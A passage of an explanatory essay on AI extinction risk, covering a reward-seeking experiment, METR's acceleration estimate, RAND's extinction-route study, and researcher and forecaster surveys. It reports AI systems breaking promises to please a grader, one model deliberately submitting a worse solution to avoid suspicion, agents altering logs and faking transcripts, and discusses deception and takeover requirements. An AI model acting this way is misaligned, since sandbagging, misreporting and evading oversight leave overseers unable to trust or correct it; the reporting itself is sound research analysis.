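An experiment published the same month may help explain why agents would go so far to get a high score. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims at high scores for their own sake behaves exactly like one that does what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two.

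Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training, each from a different stage of the model's training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are swapped. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

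Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The percentages show how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly kept its promise when the documents implied that honesty would score well, and mostly broke it when they implied the opposite. In both cases it usually followed the grader's preference over that of the company's leadership. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described conflicts between parties other than the grader, the results changed much less during training. The team had also tested the method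 on models it had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and the method correctly identified that party.

The o3 model is old, and the version OpenAI released did have safety training. The experiment covered only coding tasks, and the team limits its claims to them. But newer models show signs of the same behavior. The paper cites a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos got the answers to a task without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

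The experiment is good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended, and more direct evidence than a theorem about all possible goals. It is less clear what a model that pursues high scores would do with real power. Such a model may be fairly easy to steer while somebody is grading it. If the grader is flawed, the model will do whatever looks right to the grader, and if there is no grader, nothing ties its behaviour to what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in an extreme case it might try to seize control of the grading process. The agents at OpenAI did something like that on a small scale, though nobody has shown that they did it to get high scores.

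### AI research at twice the speed

The faster AI systems improve, the less time researchers have to fix such problems. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. It based this estimate on eleven weeks of work inside the company, where METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

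METR's main measure of Anthropic's progress was an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 this index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause. It guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

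Outsiders can only partly check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer can mark. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings.

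If the figure is right, AI must be multiplying the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.) A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently that power is used. If computing power and efficiency each used to contribute half of the growth in capability, and computing power is still growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast as before to double that growth.

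Researchers improve efficiency by having ideas and testing them, and the tests need computing power too. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the rate without more computing power therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelve times. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each produce eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025, although the amount of code is a poor measure of research.

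If the acceleration leads to further acceleration, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Anthropic has doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which is evidence against some economists' prediction that such a shortage would prevent any large speed-up. The shortage could still come later, so part of Thorstad's objection stands. METR also found that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

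Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for very capable AI, but it isn't evidence of what such an AI would try to do.

### Why none of this measures the chance of extinction

Nobody has good evidence that present models could end humanity. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the catastrophic risk from automated research by its models as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that rating for the models of 15 July, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The International AI Safety Report, published in February, found that current systems could not cause a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

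These judgements are reassuring about the models the assessors examined, but much less so about later ones. If superintelligence is a step risk, every model before the step, including the last, could deserve a low rating.

Similarly, the more worrying findings should raise an estimate of extinction only to the extent that they are more likely in a world heading for extinction than in one that is not. Suppose someone starts at 5% and thinks that incidents like the July break-in had a 90% chance of happening if AI is going to kill everyone, and a 60% chance otherwise, because new software often misbehaves. Bayes' rule then raises the estimate to 7.3%. If the second chance was 30% instead, the estimate rises to 13.6%. Nobody can look these chances up, because that would take records from many civilisations that had built advanced AI. People who accept the same account of the incident can therefore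 differ about how much it should worry them.

### RAND's three routes

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examines whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. According to lead author Michael Vermeer's article in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the three researchers were sceptical of the danger and of attempts to put a probability on it. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove this using three threats that people often regard as existential: nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate. They did not count societal collapse as extinction, however severe, if survivors could revive the species.

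The hypothesis held up best for nuclear weapons. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer and colleagues think some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are not enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would send less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. This fits the models of nuclear winter, in which even the largest war leaves some countries able to feed people. But the finding depends on the weapons that exist now, and an AI with time and factories could presumably build more.

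The team found pathogens harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. Still, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

But that figure assumes that everyone catches the disease. If a fraction *c* of the population catches it and a fraction *d* of those people die, the number of survivors is

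survivors = population × (1 − *c* × *d*)

Suppose the disease kills everyone who catches it, so that *d* is 1. If one person in 100,000 never catches it, 83,000 people survive. The population falls below 5,000 only if fewer than one person in 1.6 million escapes infection. Communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so reaching the last of them matters more than making the disease slightly deadlier. Vermeer and colleagues thought an AI would have to take further action to find and kill the survivors. They could not tell whether this scenario was a likely cause of extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

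The third route, heating the planet, gave the most surprising result. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Speeding up ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. To use the gases, an AI would have to organise their production on a huge scale and hide both the gases and their effects from people who monitor the atmosphere. The team found it unclear how AI would help to do this.

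The routes could also combine. According to the report, a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving population centres, and a small, impoverished population might die out in the next natural disaster. Estimates that consider one threat at a time will therefore tend to overstate the number of long-term survivors.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

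- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The evidence from 2026 comes closest to the third requirement. AI systems have beaten professional canvassers at raising money, and the agents at OpenAI tried to alter logs and produced false transcripts. But the agents did not fool everyone for long, and hiding a plot from every government would be much harder than hiding a cheat from a scoring program. The same agents could break into a company's computers, but that does not show they could take control of factories or weapons.

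The last requirement seems the furthest from being met. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and according to the report, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. An AI that killed most of humanity too early would therefore probably destroy itself before it could kill the survivors. This protection would weaken as robots took over more of the work. It would also not deter an AI that did not care whether it survived, though that AI might still stop working before it had killed everyone.

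None of the 2026 findings shows an AI system with the objective of killing everyone. Vermeer nonetheless thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four of these features, perhaps without meaning to.

The report concludes that none of the three routes could plausibly lead to extinction unless a person or an AI were deliberately trying to cause it, and that even a deliberate attempt would face major obstacles. It finds intent necessary partly because the three routes it chose all involve using something as a weapon. Vermeer and colleagues did not examine whether people could die as a side effect of something else an AI did.

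Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all. He opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. He favours fewer nuclear weapons, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety. The argument against a halt depends on how large the benefits are and how likely the disaster is, but the study did not measure either.

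### From a possible route to a probability

A scenario study can show that something is feasible if certain assumptions hold. One convincing route to extinction would refute the claim that AI could not possibly kill everyone, and the route through industrial gases comes close to doing so. Failing to find a route is much weaker evidence that none exists, because it depends on what three people could think of in 2025.

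The probability of extinction by deliberate attack is the chance that an AI makes a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Two people who accept every finding in the RAND report could therefore still reach very different estimates. If an attempt would have a 20% chance of succeeding, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of an attempt this century should put the risk at 10%, while someone who thinks there is a 0.1% chance of an attempt should put it at 0.02%.

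### An AI with unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to make the public more aware of these dangers, thinks the study addressed the wrong question, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million, after which the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control of the world in a similar way could then kill people by any method, over any length of time, and could hire people or manipulate them into helping.

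The point about time is strong because it undermines the argument that some people would survive. If each attempt to kill the remaining people has a chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance. Isolated communities that survived a first attack would have no protection from the next one, and they could not count on the AI's machinery breaking down if the AI had built robots to maintain it.

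But the formula assumes the attempts are independent. If the first fails because a certain kind of refuge is out of reach, the second may well fail for the same reason. People who are still free to act would also learn from each attempt. The Observatory's reply therefore works only if humanity has already lost control completely and permanently, and its historical example does not show that this is easy. German control of the Netherlands lasted five years, because countries that Germany had not conquered kept fighting. An AI would have to defeat or deceive every such country, including some with powerful AI systems of their own.

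The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence would not have to limit itself to the three threats the researchers chose. One reader replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited number of tools, and that critics should name a method the study had missed. That is a reasonable request, but meeting it would require anticipating something that, by definition, plans better than people do.

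The risk of extinction is hard to estimate separately from the risk of losing control of AI. If an AI can take control without killing many people, the obstacles described in the extinction study might only delay extinction. Defenders of the study can say that it set out to examine ways of killing everyone, and that loss of control is a different subject. RAND covered that subject in a separate report the same year, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

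Unlimited time would make it easier for an AI to kill everyone, but would not give it a reason to do so. Its reasons would be strongest while people could still stop it, when the obstacles RAND identified would also be greatest.

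## Surveys of AI researchers

The evidence about AI leaves much to judgement, so many people ask what the researchers who build it think. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers can favour slowing down without expecting extinction, and the best evidence on the probabilities they give for extinction is from 2023.

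### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the emails reached 18,459 addresses and that 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The invitation offered $50 for taking part and described the survey only vaguely, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to reply.

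Each participant saw one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. Nearly all of them also answered a more general question, for which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
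| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The share of participants who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome this bad ranged from 37.8% on the general question to 51.4% on the question about control.

None of the four questions asks about extinction alone, and people might survive permanent disempowerment. A participant who thought disempowerment with survivors nine times as likely as extinction could answer 5% while putting extinction at 0.5%. The survey therefore gives only an upper limit on the probability researchers assign to AI killing everyone. The press mostly ignored the distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines in January 2024 saying that researchers saw a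 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

Only one of the questions has an end date, and that date is a century away, so the answers show little about how much of the risk researchers expect in the next few decades.

### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose nine researchers give probabilities of 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 16%, and four of the nine give at least 10%. All three figures are close to the real results.

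If the most worried researcher changed their answer from 80% to 99%, the mean would rise to 18% and the median would stay at 5%. If that researcher had ignored the invitation, the mean would have fallen to 8% and the median to 3.5%. The mean therefore depends heavily on a few very worried people, while the median shows almost nothing about how worried they are. In the real survey, one participant in ten answered the general question by giving at least a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

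The median better describes a typical researcher's view. The mean is more useful to someone who does not know which researchers to trust, because it gives some weight to the possibility that the worried ones are right. Neither number represents a consensus in the field.

### How much the wording matters

As in 2022, participants who were asked about losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those who were asked the broader question about AI causing extinction or disempowerment. These answers contradict each other, because loss of control is only one way that AI could cause those outcomes and cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Naming a specific cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine.

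The general question assumes that superhuman machines exist and covers any extremely bad result, so its answers should arguably be the highest, but their mean is the lowest. Participants had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them how many other outcomes were possible.

The differences are much larger for forecasts of when AI will outperform people. AI Impacts asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations, a gap of 69 years.

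Differences between the questions might explain part of the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only those asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon. But even the question about tasks produced very different dates depending on the form of the answer. Participants who named the year by which all tasks had a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away. When participants instead gave the probability for particular years, their answers implied 34 years.

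Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave far lower answers, and two ways of asking the question produced estimates nearly a million times apart. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers' answers would shift that much, because the participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. This is only partly reassuring, since people can think about AI for years without comparing its danger with the odds of other unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning.

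With effects this large, the difference between 5% and 10% means little. The survey is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large they think it is.

AI researchers appear much less alarmed in a survey that didn't ask them for probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3% named an existential risk. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the team ran the survey in the summer of 2024, and that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. O'Donovan and colleagues think that surveys asking for the probability of a catastrophe hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

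The two surveys are consistent. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone can hold both views and still give extinction a 5% chance. But it is a little strange to give a technology a 5% chance of killing or permanently disempowering everyone and worry more about something else. Either researchers care most about harms they can already see, or many of them aren't very confident in the 5% estimate.

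### Who answers

A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size, but the results could still be heavily biased. If researchers who would give at least a 10% chance of disaster were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, their true share of the field would be between 23% and 35%, instead of the 38% to 51% in the results. For their true share to be as low as 5%, they would need to have been roughly 12 to 20 times as likely to reply. That is hard to believe, because the invitation barely mentioned the subject and 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

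In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) add that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. This makes some kinds of bias less likely, but people who ignored the email might still have answered differently from similar people who replied.

The choice of whom to invite can matter even more. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups how likely human-level AI was to lead to an existential catastrophe (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The mean answer was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among the hundred most cited AI authors, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. More than two thirds of the replies came from the conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, so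 the overall mean of 18% mainly reflects the views of people already interested in the question. The 2023 survey avoided this problem by inviting authors from the whole field.

AI researchers' estimates could also be too low because of who chooses to enter the field, as Kestin and Soares (2026) suggest in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People who think AI will probably kill everyone have a good reason not to spend their lives improving it.

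### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

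Participants rated how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and want researchers to worry about catastrophic risks.

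Many people do not fit neatly into either cluster. Of the participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible if someone thinks the risk is real but much smaller than the strongest warnings suggest.

Field also asked how well participants knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, a term for the argument that nearly any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Sixty-three percent of participants had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Another was scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among participants who knew that subject fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared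 with 41% of the others.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. This is plausible for the off switch, because a researcher who has never heard the argument that an AI would avoid shutdown cannot have rejected it.

But the link could run the other way, with worry leading people to read about AI safety. The safety researchers in the sample know the terms because of their job, and they probably account for part of the pattern. Sceptics may also have looked at the basic argument, found it weak and seen no reason to learn the vocabulary. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The most worried participants knew slightly less about the technical side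 of machine learning.

Field gave each survey participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants' opinions hardly changed, which counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments to be persuaded. This evidence is limited, though, because participants read for only a few minutes and only 87 of them reached the last part of the survey.

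Kestin and Soares found a bigger effect at Harvard in March 2026. Soares summarised the case in his and Yudkowsky's book, then discussed objections with Kestin and took questions. Eighty-nine people estimated the risk before and after the event. The question was worded almost the same as in the 2023 survey, but it assumed that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Among those who had known little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 percentage points, and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. So hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least in the short term.

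However, familiarity did not predict attendees' estimates before the event. Their median was already about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers. They had all chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that choice seems to have predicted their views better than how much they had read. This is consistent with concern coming before familiarity. Properly testing which comes first would require randomly assigning sceptical researchers to months of study and asking for their estimates again long afterwards.

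### What AI researchers know about extinction

Grace and colleagues stress that their participants are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Progress in 2026 supports this warning. Participants in the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but it took less than three. Researchers' forecasts have not always been too cautious. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, participants in the later surveys predicted later dates for 15 than the 2016 participants had.

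An estimate of extinction risk also depends on matters outside computer science, such as how governments would respond to early accidents and whether a pathogen could reach every remote island, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of these. They are better placed to judge what future systems will be like, and their answers on this are mixed. The median participant thought only one of eleven traits, acting to gain power, was less likely than not to appear in some advanced systems by 2043. Over half said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, but 54% also called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

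Opinions may have changed since 2023, when 35% of participants said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 38% preferred faster progress. The survey that Sandle reported in 2026 found a majority for slowing or stopping, but the questions differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports that, over the nine months to spring 2026, its panel came to expect a greater impact from AI.

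Researchers' estimates of extinction risk barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median answer to the main extinction question stayed at 5%, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, even though ChatGPT came out between the surveys and the expected date for machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer.

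## Forecasting tournaments and why the two sides do not converge

Superforecasters, unlike AI researchers, have proven skill at forecasting, but they proved it on questions resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helps to run, put members of both groups on the same teams and offered prizes for persuasive arguments. The organisers hoped that months of discussion would bring the groups' estimates together. The estimates moved only slightly closer, and the institute has since tried to find out why.

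### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these numbers, apparently by mistake, since 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. Only about thirty specialised in AI and about ten in nuclear weapons.

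Ezra Karger, an economist who ran the tournament with Tetlock, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in the podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, talked with their teammates, and revised their answers. Next the organisers mixed the two groups, and finally each team saw what the other teams had forecast. Participants also wrote out their reasons, and those whose explanations their teammates found most useful won cash.

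The organisers could score forecasts about 2024 by waiting to see what happened. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which Tetlock (2022) discusses in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the most accurate of these predictions earned the highest scores. The idea is that careful people with the same evidence should end up near the best available estimate, so someone who reasons well should be able to predict it. But the method cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares, and it favours people who know how the other participants think.

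### What they forecast

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For a particular cause, the expert figure comes from the people who specialise in it.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Global catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
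| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers, for which they had long historical records. Karger took this as evidence that the experts were not simply bad at handling small probabilities, because if they were, they would have exaggerated every risk.

Biological risks are missing from the table because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas. The organisers asked about pathogens only in a short survey after the tournament. The superforecasters' median probability of a global catastrophe was 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 1% from natural ones. For extinction, it was 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.0018% from natural ones. They thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of a global catastrophe, at 4%, and AI the most likely cause of extinction. They also rated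 extinction by nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen, whereas Ord rates existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics as over thirty times as likely as from nuclear war.

The nuclear figures look too high. The superforecasters' median estimates were 4% for a nuclear catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction from one, which implies that about one such catastrophe in 54 would kill everyone. Dividing one median by another is rough, but the error is unlikely to be huge. Luke Oman, a climate modeller, put the chance of extinction after a full nuclear winter at no more than 1 in 10,000. The nuclear experts' 0.55% would be far above Oman's figure even if they had been certain that the war would happen. Either the experts had in mind a cause of extinction that the climate models leave out, or they wrote a small percentage to mean "very unlikely".

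There is other evidence for the second explanation. The wording effect that worried Grace and colleagues came from the institute's survey of the public. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, which lay between the estimates of the two tournament groups. It fell to 1 in 30 million when people saw the odds of some rare events first. In a follow-up survey the institute left out the rarest events, and several people chose the lowest number on the list. As of 2024, the institute had not run this comparison with experts or superforecasters.

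The relative gap over AI is also much smaller for later dates. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%). It was 37 times as high for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and eight times as high for 2100. In the survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk by 2200 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour) arrives by 2070. The experts said 7% and the superforecasters 3%.

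The groups were also closer on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of a hundred new researchers among the risks. The superforecasters favoured nuclear risk only in an exercise after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world that was not yet spending anything on these problems.

### Why few participants changed their minds

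Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger was reluctant to credit the debate for even this narrowing, because people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time and the news may have reassured the experts.

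Some of the discussion was poor. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book. A superforecaster replied that the book was only one philosopher's opinion, and they made no further progress. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* complained of slow, written exchanges with strangers. One had spent about ninety minutes on a single forecast and had forgotten the reasoning behind it by the time anyone responded, often more than a week later.

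The participants were also unusual. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. That could have left experts who were more worried than their colleagues, though Karger pointed out that the most worried specialists may have been too busy to take part. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were just wrong, so those who remained may be more worried than superforecasters typically are.

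Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation. Participants may have looked for support for what they already believed, and done so more freely because nobody could prove them wrong for decades. If participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, four months of argument should have changed somebody's mind. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

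That fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler one. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how worried other people are doesn't show that the worry is misplaced.

The same caution applies to reciprocal scoring. The 20% of superforecasters who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave a median probability of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The top 20% of AI experts by the same measure, only five people, gave 0.24%. Both figures are well below their groups' medians. If people who predict other forecasters well also tend to predict events well, the lower figures deserve more weight. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with each other for years.

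### The first accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The most striking results concerned AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The percentages show the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
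| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The same few advances in language models produced all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that, but it is still a reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI improves.

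The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 600,000 from the experts and 320,000 from the superforecasters. In each of these cases the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon removal.

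Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Such rules offer little guidance on extinction, since a rule that predicts no change will predict survival every year, whatever the risk.

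The institute had hoped to use participants' short-term accuracy to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust. It divided them into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent difference between the groups in how much risk they saw by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and perceived risk were all close to zero. Karger had expected something like this. People who disagreed about extinction had made similar forecasts for the next few years, so those forecasts could not show which side was more accurate.

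More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

Some readers thought the case for concern never got a fair hearing in the tournament. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was not enough time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

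The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a much smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. The participants were eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people seriously concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the concerned participants, so that side is unlikely to have lacked competent advocates.

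The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

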